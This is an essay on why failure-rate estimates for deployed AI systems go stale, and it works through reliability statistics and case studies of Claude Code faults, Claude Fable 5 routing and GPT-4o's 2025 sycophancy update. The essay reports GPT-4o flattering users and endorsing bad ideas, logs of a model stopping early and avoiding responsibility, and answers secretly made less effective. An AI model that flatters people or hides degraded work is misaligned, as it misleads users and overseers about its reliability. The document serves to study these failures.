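# Why reliability estimates for deployed AI go out of date: model updates, shifting uses and user feedback

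## What a failure rate assumes about the future

In engineering, reliability is the probability that a system does its job for a stated time under stated conditions. Engineers estimate it for pumps, brakes and aircraft computers, and since the early 1970s they have estimated it for software too. Their usual method is to run the system, record its failures, and infer from the record how often it will fail later. Developers and regulators now want the same kind of estimate for artificial intelligence, such as how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice or a driverless car causes a crash.

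People estimate a failure rate from a past period and use it to make decisions about a future one. With a deployed AI system, the two periods can differ considerably because developers change the model and the software around it, people bring it new kinds of work, and its answers affect what they ask next. How much of the estimate still holds after these changes, and whether monitoring can make up for the rest, depends first on how the estimate was made.

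### From counts to a probability

A *demand* is one occasion on which the system has to do its job, such as a message to a chatbot, a task handed to a software agent, or a mile driven. The *probability of failure on demand* (pfd) is the chance that the system fails in a defined way on one randomly chosen demand. Each kind of failure has its own pfd. For example, a chatbot might misstate a date once in 200 messages and help someone make a poison once in ten million. *Exposure* is the number of demands, miles or hours over which someone counted the failures.

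Software failures can be given a probability because chance determines which input comes next. Butler and Finelli note in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that software does not wear out. Its faults are there from the beginning, and a given input either triggers one or does not. In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) therefore assume that inputs reach the program according to some distribution. They define the probability of failure on demand (pfd) as the probability that the program gives an incorrect output on an input drawn from that distribution. A language model that picks its words partly at random adds a second source of chance, so the same message may fail once and pass the next time. The definition still applies, but each input now has its own probability of failure.

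The usual model treats demands on the system as a Bernoulli process, like repeated tosses of one biased coin. It assumes that the outcome of each demand is independent of all earlier ones and that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is the same number p throughout. A failure process whose probabilities do not change over time is called *stationary*.

Demands may also not be independent. Many programs keep a memory of what they have just processed, so one demand can affect the next. If a program regularly returns to a known starting state, Ladkin and Littlewood count the whole sequence of inputs between two resets as a single demand. By that rule, a single demand on a chatbot would naturally be a whole conversation, but a chatbot that carries memories from one conversation to the next would still not satisfy the rule.

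Suppose now that the model does hold. The system gets through one demand with probability 1 − p, and through n demands in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Someone has seen n demands without a failure and wants to claim that the pfd is below p. If the true pfd were p or worse, so clean a run would come up with probability (1 − p)ⁿ at most. Claiming 95% confidence means requiring that probability to be no more than 5%:

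(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up slightly, and the approximation is good whenever p is small. After n demands without failure, the highest pfd compatible with the record at 95% confidence is 3/n, called the *zero-failure bound*. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

| Claim: pfd below | Failure-free demands, 95% confidence | Failure-free demands, 99% confidence | Time for 95%, at a million demands a day |
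|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 | about 4 minutes |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 | about 7 hours |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 46 million | 30 days |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | about 8 years |

A single failure in the run raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so a run with no failures gives the lowest bound possible for its length. Estimates of how far a driverless car must travel to be shown safe use the same arithmetic, with miles in place of demands. The 5% of doubt covers only the risk that a bad system had a lucky run. It leaves out the risk that the chance of failure changed during the test or will change afterwards, and the risk that some failures went unnoticed. Ladkin and Littlewood make perfect detection of failures a condition of using the formula.

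### How far testing can go

Even for a system that never changes, there is a limit to how much reliability anyone can demonstrate. The classic statement of this limit is Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993). In their leading example, they asked how anyone could know that software met the requirement for a critical system in a civil airliner, which is to cause fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. That requirement is less extreme than it sounds, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years.

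Their argument is Bayesian, meaning that it starts from an observer's prior belief about the failure rate and updates it on the evidence. If an observer with no opinion beforehand watches the system run for t₀ hours without failure, the probability that it will run a further t hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a clean record gives only even odds of an equally long failure-free period to come. An observer who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours has to watch a billion first. Butler and Finelli calculated the testing time for a similar requirement, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. Testing one copy would take over a million years, and testing 10,000 copies side by side would take 114 years.

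A strong prior belief would shorten the wait, but it needs evidence, and Littlewood and Strigini examined the possible sources. Finding and fixing faults improves a program, but with sharply diminishing returns, because the faults left after early fixes are the rare ones. In their data from a command and control system, total running time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

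A development method's good record provides limited reassurance. After n successes in n projects, an observer who began without an opinion should expect the next to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), so even after ten straight successes there is a one in twelve chance of failure. Separately written backup versions tend to fail together on the inputs that are hard for everyone. Mathematical proofs apply to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Combining all these sources of evidence gives somewhat more confidence, in their judgement, but nowhere near enough. They preferred to design the surroundings so that nobody needs such a number from software, and cited guidelines for the British nuclear industry under which assessors never assume a probability of failure on demand better than 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software.

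*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) responds with the safety record of commercial jets. About 27,000 were in service at the time, and in nearly 30 years no airliner carrying passengers had been destroyed because software written to the avionics standard DO-178B failed to carry out its requirements correctly. This impressive record rests on the very large amount of operational use that Littlewood and Strigini said would be necessary. It excludes cases in which the requirements themselves were unsafe, including the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which a passenger would count as failures.

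Few claims about AI systems involve failure rates close to one in a billion. For a claim of 1 in 100,000, a busy chatbot could log enough uses in a morning. Gathering enough data is easy at these less demanding levels, and the weak point is the assumption that the failure rate p stays constant.

### The pfd as a weighted average

The pfd looks like a property of the system, but it belongs just as much to the system's use. Engineers describe that use with an *operational profile*, which Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, calls a quantitative characterization of how a system will be used. In its simplest form it is a list of the kinds of demand with the share of each. Write s₁, s₂ and so on for the shares, which add up to 1, and f₁, f₂ and so on for the probability that the system fails on a demand of each kind. Then

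pfd = s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + … + sₖfₖ.

This identity follows from the rules of probability and holds for any system. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, use it to assess classifiers, programs that sort inputs such as images into categories. In one demonstration they divided a square of artificial data points into 62,500 small cells and estimated the classifier's error probability in each. A plain average over the cells gave 0.30%, while weighting each cell by how likely inputs were to fall into it gave 0.49% for the same classifier with the same errors. Dong and colleagues also warn that developers often balance their training data across categories, so the data may not represent the profile the system will meet. Littlewood (2015), in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*,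 posted to an engineers' mailing list, suggested speaking of the reliability of a "(software, environment) pair".

An invented example shows how an assistant's probability of failure on demand (pfd) depends on its mix of tasks. Routine questions make up 99% of its requests, and it fails on one in a million of them. Long tasks make up the other 1%, and it fails on one in 10,000 of those. Its pfd is about 2 in a million, and the long tasks account for half of that.

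A system can become less reliable without any change to its software, because the shares of different kinds of demand can change. If long tasks grow from 1% of use to 10%, the pfd rises to about 11 in a million, more than five times the old figure. It follows from the identity that if no kind of demand has grown its share by more than a factor of c, the pfd cannot have grown by more than c. The old evidence therefore still supports a bound on the pfd, but one weakened by the largest relative increase in any share. For example, three million clean demands support a pfd below 1 in a million, but if the share of some kind of demand has since grown from 0.1% to 10%, they support only a pfd below 1 in 10,000.

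If a kind of demand was absent from the record, the factor is infinite, and the past failure rate puts no limit on the future one. Ladkin and Littlewood have such a case in mind when they insist that the future distribution of inputs be identical to the past one, not merely similar. Some critical software stops its normal function and enters a maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of inputs. If the operating history contains no instance of that combination, a new customer whose equipment occasionally produces it will see failures that could not have been predicted from that history.

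Changes in the failure probabilities are worse, because the old record sets no such limit on them. If an update in the invented example leaves the shares unchanged but raises the failure probability on routine questions from 1 to 5 in a million, the pfd triples. The counts from the old version would not have ruled out a thousandfold increase either. Littlewood and Strigini likewise say that the possible increase in unreliability from a single bad fix to a conventional program is unbounded, and that the only way they see to gain confidence in a fix is to run the program for a long time afterwards without trouble.

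Finally, shares and failure probabilities can both change because of what the system does. People who get good answers begin to trust it with harder work. Developers collect users' ratings of its outputs and train the next version on them. Someone finds a wording that makes it misbehave and uses that wording again. Each of these is a *feedback loop*, a process in which a system's outputs change the data, users or outcomes that later affect its behaviour or evaluation. Feedback can raise the sum by making requests that are likely to fail a larger share of use. If one message in 10,000 comes from a person who has found a request that makes the system fail half the time, those messages alone bring the pfd to at least 1 in 20,000, no matter how many ordinary messages the system handled correctly before.

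### Whether the coin model is worth keeping

Daniels and Tudor think that engineers should mostly stop treating runs of a program like coin tosses. One of their examples is a program with a counter that overflows on the 65,536th run, so it succeeds 65,535 times in a row and is then certain to fail. Another is a program that mishandles 29 February. If it had started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failing, then failed on 29 February 2020. They add that running a million copies for an hour each gives no evidence about what one copy does in its second hour.

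Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replied that the examples break the conditions for using the model, and so cannot show that the model is flawed. Littlewood and Strigini also disagreed with the examples, in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*. Ladkin seems right on the logic. The formula assumes that runs are independent, like coin tosses, and a counter that keeps track of every earlier run breaks that assumption, so nobody should have used the formula on it.

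The practical worry remains despite the reply, because the person counting failures often cannot tell that a condition does not hold. In an example Ladkin and Littlewood themselves give, a developer assured assessors that a program did not use GPS signals, but when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly. Both sides would place much the same restrictions on a developer. Daniels and Tudor say that the claim holds only for the version tested, on the same hardware and under an identical operational profile, and that after any change the count starts again unless someone can justify keeping the old data. An AI service that updates its model and gains new users every month meets hardly any of these conditions.

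### Why worn-out hardware is easier

Hardware failure rates also change over time. Pumps corrode and metal fatigues, so a ten-year-old part fails more often than a new one. Engineers can account for this because the change follows a pattern they can find in past data. They describe it with a hazard rate, the rate at which parts of a given age fail among those still working. In one common model, the Weibull distribution, the hazard at age t is proportional to t raised to some power, which engineers estimate from parts that have already failed. If the power is 2, a part twice as old is four times as likely to fail in the next hour. Thousands of nearly identical units went into service at different times, so engineers can use the failures of older units to predict those of newer ones. Testers can also get failure data sooner by adding heat or load, since more stress generally makes parts fail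 earlier.

A changing failure rate does not by itself ruin an estimate. Nor does use that shifts at random, if the shifts can be described. Soyer and Özekici (2003), in *Reliability of software with an operational profile*, model software whose users move randomly between operations with different failure characteristics. Change that follows no known law does harm an estimate. When a company replaces a model for all its users on one day, there are no longer-running copies of the new version to learn from. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software also lacks the continuity that makes stress tests informative. Its failures come from particular combinations of events rather than from too much of some measurable strain.

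The contrast is still one of degree. Complex hardware also has design faults, and Littlewood and Strigini dismiss the idea that building a function in hardware removes them. Hardware manufacturers revise parts, and makers of conventional software often ship patches. Reliability engineers were worrying about patches long before chatbots became a concern.

Older engineering fields can sometimes carry trust in a product across a design change. Designers alter one weak part, show by test that the new part is better, leave the rest alone, and let the product run long enough to build a record before changing it again. Littlewood and Strigini accept this reasoning where the interactions between parts are simple and well understood. They doubt it for large programs, some of which reach a point where a fix is as likely to do harm as good. It applies even less well to a neural network, because further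 training can adjust all the network's internal weights together, leaving no part unchanged.

### What a monthly update does to the count

Frequent releases limit how low a pfd the zero-failure bound can support. If a service handles a million demands a day and releases a new version every 30 days, each version sees 30 million demands. After one day without a failure, the bound on a version's pfd is 3 in a million. After 30 days without a failure, it is 3 in 30 million, or 1 in 10 million, which is the lowest it can reach because the version is then replaced. Supporting a pfd of 1 in a billion would take about eight years without a failure or an update.

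A service with 100 million demands a day could support a claim of 1 failure in a billion within a month, so the largest providers get enough demands overall. High volume helps much less with rarer kinds of use. In the smaller service, a type of request that makes up one demand in 10,000 occurs 3,000 times in the life of a version, and 3,000 clean answers support a failure probability of only 1 in 1,000 for that type. If those requests are the dangerous ones, the figure of 1 in 10 million for the whole service gives little reassurance.

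Littlewood and Strigini's formula can also be applied to the same 30-day schedule. If we start with no opinion about a new version and it runs for ten days without a failure, the probability that it will also get through its remaining 20 days without one is 10/30, or one in three. The probability rises to one in two after 15 failure-free days and reaches nine in ten only after 27, with three days left.

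The reasoning so far treats each version as a new system and carries over no evidence from earlier versions, which is the strictest approach. An assessor may have good grounds to think that the new version is much like the old one. With methods such as conservative Bayesian inference, which starts from the least favourable prior belief that the assessor can justify, the assessor can try to use those grounds to count some of the old version's record towards the new one. Without such grounds, the new version has no operating exposure to count on release day.

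## Claude Code in spring 2026: changes around an unchanged model

In March and April 2026, programmers complained that Claude Code had become forgetful, hasty and quick to give up. Claude Code is a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic. It gives a Claude model access to a user's files and commands so that the model can read, edit and test code over many steps. Many users suspected that Anthropic had quietly weakened the model. Anthropic said it had not, but the complaints were justified. The company's report of 23 April, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, traced them to three changes in the *harness*, the software around a model, which includes its standing instructions, default settings, memory, tools and caching.

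### What Anthropic changed

Claude models can reason in writing before they act, and an effort setting controls how much they reason. When Anthropic brought Opus 4.6 to Claude Code in February, it set the default effort to high. For some users, the model reasoned so long that the screen seemed frozen. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default to medium, which affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 users who had not changed the setting.

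Anthropic's tests had shown that medium effort scored slightly lower and ran much faster on most tasks, and the company judged that a good trade. It announced the new default in a dialog box and later made the setting easier to find, yet most users stayed on medium. When Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team explained the decision on the forum Hacker News, posting as bcherny, one user replied that they had learned of the new default only when the output "nosedived", and had spent perhaps a day fixing the resulting problems. Anthropic restored the high default on 7 April.

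The caching bug began on 26 March, when Anthropic tried to make resuming old sessions faster and cheaper. A server can cache the processed text of a conversation so that it doesn't have to process it again for the next message. After an hour without activity, the cached text was usually gone and the server had to reprocess the whole conversation. To shorten the text, Anthropic decided to delete the model's old reasoning once, when such a session resumed. A programming error made the deletion repeat on every later turn of the session, so the model kept only its latest block of reasoning and continued working without a record of why it had made its earlier edits. The repeated deletions also prevented the server from reusing cached text, and Anthropic believes this is why some users hit their usage limits sooner than they expected.

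The bug affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The faulty code got past human and automated reviews, several layers of software tests and the staff's own daily use of the product. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. One ran only inside Anthropic, and the other, a change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers took over a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April.

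On 16 April Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length, and added a brevity instruction to Claude Code's system prompt, the text a model receives before any user message. The instruction limited models to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. It also applied to Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Anthropic had tested the instruction internally for several weeks and found no loss in performance. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Opus models, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

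A 3% drop is easy to miss. Suppose a model solves 80% of 500 test tasks and the 3% means three percentage points. The difference between two such runs has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so chance often produces a three-point gap. Testers would need about 1,400 tasks per version for a three-point drop to equal twice the standard error, or fewer if they compared the versions task by task. Anthropic published no comparable figure for the effort change or the caching bug, so outsiders cannot tell how much either one raised the rate of failed tasks.

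### Why the complaints looked like noise

| Change | In force | Who met it |
|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 who kept the default |
| Old reasoning deleted on every turn | 26 March to 10 April | Users of the same models who resumed a session after an hour idle |
| Brevity instruction | 16 to 20 April | Users of Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |

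At least one of these changes was in force on 41 of the 47 days from 4 March to 20 April, but different users had trouble at different times. Someone who had manually selected high effort and finished each job in one sitting would not have noticed a problem until 16 April. Someone who often resumed work from the previous day would have had trouble for two weeks from 26 March, then seen a recovery. Anthropic started looking into reports in early March but at first could not distinguish them from the usual variation in user feedback. Fortune (2026) reported that some users felt "gaslit" by the company's response.

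When a change affects only one kind of demand, its effect on the overall probability of failure on demand (pfd) is proportional to that kind's share of use. If resumed sessions are 5% of all use and a bug doubles their failure rate from 10% to 20%, the overall pfd rises from 10% to 10.5%, which would be hard to detect from a week's complaints.

For some people the increase would be far larger. Anthropic called resumed sessions a corner case, but the programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote, in a post also titled *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, that he had 11 of them open. He estimated that he spent more time in resumed sessions than in fresh ones. If more than half his use was in resumed sessions, the same invented bug would raise his failure rate from 10% to over 15%. No single pfd for Claude Code would have described both his experience and the average user's.

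### What one user's logs can show

The most detailed outside evidence came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that she published an analysis of 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls. The same counts appear in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, a text that Claude wrote from the logs and the GitHub user benvanik (2026) posted. The model read 6.6 files for every file it edited between 30 January and 12 February, and 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6% to 34%. Users interrupted it 0.9 times per thousand tool calls in the early period and 5.9 times in the later one.

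These figures suggest a real decline, but Anthropic's explanation accounts for only part of it. The number of files read per edit had already dropped to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before Anthropic lowered the default effort. A better candidate is a change mentioned in Cherny's reply. On 9 February, with the launch of Opus 4.6, Claude Code switched to a mode in which the model decides how long to reason. The logs stop on 1 April, so they cover about a week of the caching bug and none of the brevity instruction. The analysis attributed the decline to shallower reasoning, and estimated that the model's typical reasoning had shrunk by about two-thirds by late February. In early March Claude Code began to hide the reasoning, so users could no longer see how much the model did. Cherny replied that this setting changed only the display.

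The user's work had changed too. In February they ran one to three sessions at a time, and in March five to ten or more across ten projects. Requests to the model rose from 1,498 to 119,341. There is also much less data from the early period, about 1,200 edits compared with some 15,000 in the March period. The count from the user's script is weak evidence, because the user wrote the script in response to the behaviour it detects. It caught the model stopping early or avoiding responsibility 173 times from 8 March, and never before that date. The model, the harness and the operational profile all changed within about six weeks, and logs from one set of projects cannot separate their effects.

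### Faults in the servers

In April 2026 Anthropic could say that its API, the service through which other companies' software calls a model directly, was unaffected, but it could not say this seven months earlier. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs in the systems that run Anthropic's models. One of them, a routing error, began on 5 August 2025 and sent some short requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long texts. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, but a routine load-balancing change on 29 August raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

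The other faults date from late August. A misconfiguration on one type of chip occasionally gave a high probability to words that did not belong, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers. Engineers also rewrote the code that picks each next word and removed an old workaround they thought was no longer needed. The workaround had been hiding a compiler bug, which could now exclude the most probable word. The bug appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated conditions, such as whether debugging tools were on.

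The routing error also violated the assumption that demands fail independently. Once the wrong server had handled a request, it was likely to handle the follow-ups, so failures clustered in particular conversations. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server, while others saw nothing unusual.

Anthropic had first tested changes on small groups of users, but its evaluations still missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The company promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous checks on its live systems. The following spring, its evaluations again failed at first to reproduce the problems users were reporting. Checks on the servers might not have helped much, since the new faults were in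 Claude Code itself. After the April report, Anthropic promised to have more staff use the public version of the product, run broad tests on each model for every change to the system prompt, and release risky changes gradually.

### Requests to Fable 5 that another model answered

In June 2026 users complained about a change Anthropic had made deliberately. Its new model, Claude Fable 5, came with classifiers, programs that screened each request for certain subjects. If a request seemed to be about cybersecurity or biology, Anthropic's apps sent it to the weaker Opus 4.8. Constellation Research quotes the company as saying that users would see a notice and a label naming the model that answered, and that the conversation would then stay on Opus until the user switched back.

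Anthropic's handling of requests about building frontier AI models caused most of the anger. Fable 5 still answered these requests, but Anthropic deliberately made the answers less effective and did not tell the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company had disclosed this in the model's 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic later apologised and said that, as a remedy, these requests too would now "visibly fall back to Opus 4.8", in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026).

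Fable 5 was hard to measure even when switches to another model were disclosed. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Claude Code recorded each switch in a separate log entry, so evaluators had to search the logs to find which model had done a task. The testing firm Vals AI ran a set of graduate-level science questions and had Opus 4.8 answer those that were refused, which gave a score of 93%. When it counted refusals as failures, the score was 56%. Both scores are correct, but they measure different things about the same product, and both could change whenever Anthropic adjusts the classifiers.

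### Detecting a change from outside

Users had similar suspicions about AI models before Claude Code existed. In 2023, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, users accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 "dumber", and OpenAI denied making significant changes to its models after release. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) then compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 on the same questions. In the paper's first edition, GPT-4's accuracy at saying whether a number was prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%.

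The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. When they tried composite numbers, they found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always "composite". The model's habitual guess had changed, and the test had measured that guess rather than any skill at identifying primes. They made a similar point about a programming test. The June version had begun to wrap its code in formatting marks, and Chen, Zaharia and Zou had counted the result as code that would not run. Chen and colleagues later used a balanced set of primes and composites, and accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%.

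The objection is right about capability, but a reliability estimate measures behaviour. A company whose software ran GPT-4's code directly would have seen failures in June that it had not seen in March, even if the model was just as capable. The study is not evidence of silent changes, however, because OpenAI had openly labelled the two versions as different, as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*.

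Chauvin and colleagues wanted a test cheap enough to run every hour. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, a word or piece of a word, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. The test sends the letter "x", asks for one token, and repeats this to collect two batches of answers at different times. It averages each token's log probability within each batch, then takes the absolute difference between the batches for each token and averages those differences. To judge whether the result is larger than chance would produce, it shuffles the answers between the batches many times and counts how often a random split gives a difference at least as large. In trials on small open models, the test could detect a single step of further training. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices.

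They followed 189 endpoints, meaning particular models at particular providers, for over four months. They flagged 37 suspected changes, almost all in models whose weights are public. Two providers replied to questions but would not discuss details, and two did not reply. The 19 OpenAI endpoints showed no change in a combined 6.9 years of observation. By the zero-failure bound, that record is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to about 0.43 detectable changes per endpoint per year, half the average rate across all providers. The method cannot distinguish a new model from a new chip or system prompt, and only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on a large API marketplace returned log probabilities.

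A later method, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), needs only the model's output. It searches for prompts on which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. With randomness set to zero, small hardware fluctuations decide the tie, so repeated requests give both answers. Even a slight change to the model can break the tie, and one answer then disappears. An unchanged model with an even tie will still give the same token three times in a row in a quarter of cases, so the researchers averaged over five prompts and counted only shifts that lasted at least four days. Over 23 days they found changes on 8 of 53 endpoints. One change had a public explanation. On 29 January the provider Together AI had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different 14-billion-parameter one.

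Other tests are for resellers, which may advertise one model and serve a cheaper one. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, send 250 requests spread over five simple questions, such as picking a number from a list, and compare the spread of answers with that from a trusted source. Each question gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the two services behave alike. With equal weights, they combine the five values as

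T = ⅕ Σ tan(π(½ − pⱼ)), overall p ≈ ½ − arctan(T)/π.

If four questions give p-values of 0.5 and one gives 0.001, the overall p-value is 0.005, so a single revealing question is enough. Across 240 pairings of 16 models, the test caught most substitutions, and each audit cost less than five cents on the models priced. It can also flag a genuine model when only its settings differ. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) explains that a dishonest provider could evade any such test by recognising the unusual queries and sending those to the real model.

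None of these API tests would have caught the problems in Claude Code in spring 2026, because the API had not changed. To find the caching bug, an outside tester would have had to start a programming task in Claude Code, leave it for more than an hour, and then resume it.

### What a dated snapshot fixes

A *model snapshot* is one fixed set of model weights, the learned numbers inside the model, and it usually has a dated name, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. A provider that keeps its word will not train a snapshot further under the same name, but it can still redirect the name to another model, as Together AI did. In *Claude Opus 4.8がnerfされた可能性の検証v2*, a Claude user writing in Japanese reads Anthropic's documents as promising fixed weights and configuration for each model name on the API, and lists what can still vary: the systems that serve the model, the system prompt in Anthropic's apps, the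 effort setting, the fallback to other models and the version of Claude Code. Claude Code is updated often. Anthropic fixed the caching bug in version 2.1.101 on 10 April and withdrew the brevity instruction in version 2.1.116 on 20 April.

Customers who call a model snapshot through the API from their own software control the instructions, the effort setting and the conversation history, so the three spring faults would not have affected them. They would still have been exposed to the server faults of August 2025.

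Users of a finished product have less control and often cannot tell what has changed. Hatherley calls this problem *update opacity*, and Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) discuss it in *Update Opacity*. It occurs when even expert users cannot explain why a system's current version gives a different output from the previous version on the same input. Sometimes the information does not exist in usable form, as when Anthropic's own engineers did not yet know about the caching bug. It may be recorded where users are unlikely to look, like the log entries for Fable 5. Or people may see it and still not act on it, as with the dialog box about effort.

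Ferrario and Hatherley propose that developers disclose a change only when it is large enough to affect how far users should rely on the system, because a notice for every update would overwhelm people. That rule would have covered the effort change but not the brevity instruction, since Anthropic's tests had shown no loss to disclose. InfoQ quotes a commenter who asked Anthropic to at least tell users whenever the system prompt changes.

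Even a list of the dates of changes would help someone who keeps their own failure counts. Suppose a company has run 300,000 demands through a product without a failure, which supports a pfd below 1 in 100,000 at 95% confidence. It then learns that the harness changed after the first 200,000. If it has no grounds for counting the earlier runs, it can still use the last 100,000, which support a pfd below 3 in 100,000 at the same confidence. If it never learns of the change, it will keep claiming a pfd below 1 in 100,000.

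## GPT-4o in April 2025: user ratings as a training signal

In late April 2025, a year before the faults in Claude Code, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. This release changed the model itself, whereas the Claude Code faults came from the software around a model whose weights had not changed. Users complained at once that the new version praised almost anything they typed. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential" (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, first published in The New York Times).

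Researchers call this behaviour *sycophancy*, meaning that a model flatters users or agrees with them even when they are wrong. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists effects worse than flattery, such as fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account OpenAI published a few days earlier. A careful count of how often GPT-4o endorsed bad plans in early April would have been out of date by the end of the month.

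### What the update changed

To train a chat model, OpenAI starts with a base model, trains it on example answers written by people or existing models, and then applies reinforcement learning. In that last stage, the model writes answers to prompts, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules of behaviour (the Model Spec), and whether users like it. The weight of each signal affects how the finished model behaves.

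The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers to accurate ones. The update also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

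Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately. In an invented example, the primary signal scores an honest answer three points above a flattering one, and each of four changes cuts that lead by one point. When any one change is tested alone, the honest answer still leads by two points, but with all four in place, the flattering answer leads by one. Separate tests can't rule out this reversal, and ten optional changes can be combined in 1,024 ways, so only a test of the exact combination users will get can show how it will behave for them.

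OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no figures for the separate changes. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler account, in which staff concluded that training had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. It is also unclear whether OpenAI had trained on user ratings before. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was surprised that OpenAI had collected them for years but apparently not trained on them until then. However, OpenAI's first account describes such ratings as a regular part of how it teaches its models, so the company may have used them earlier in some other form.

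### Why the tests did not stop it

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which ran the combined model on fixed sets of prompts covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good. But none of the tests in the release process measured sycophancy, even though the Model Spec discouraged it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm caused by malicious users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that OpenAI's rival Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022.

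OpenAI next ran A/B tests, giving different versions to different groups of users and comparing the results. Its engineers had made many candidates and kept the few that scored best on intelligence and safety. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers from one candidate, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to ChatGPT each day.

The people who tested the model by hand were less happy with it. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team found that HH felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI's account says that hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers worried more about tone and style. Three employees remembered the team setting up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, experts had warned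 the company about the model, but it relied on the good numbers from users.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April, and it reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

That previous version, GG, dated from late March and also had problems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among them. OpenAI kept GG to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding. A rollback restores the old version's failure rate, whatever it was, and OpenAI's release tests had not measured sycophancy when it approved GG either.

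### From an answer to the next model

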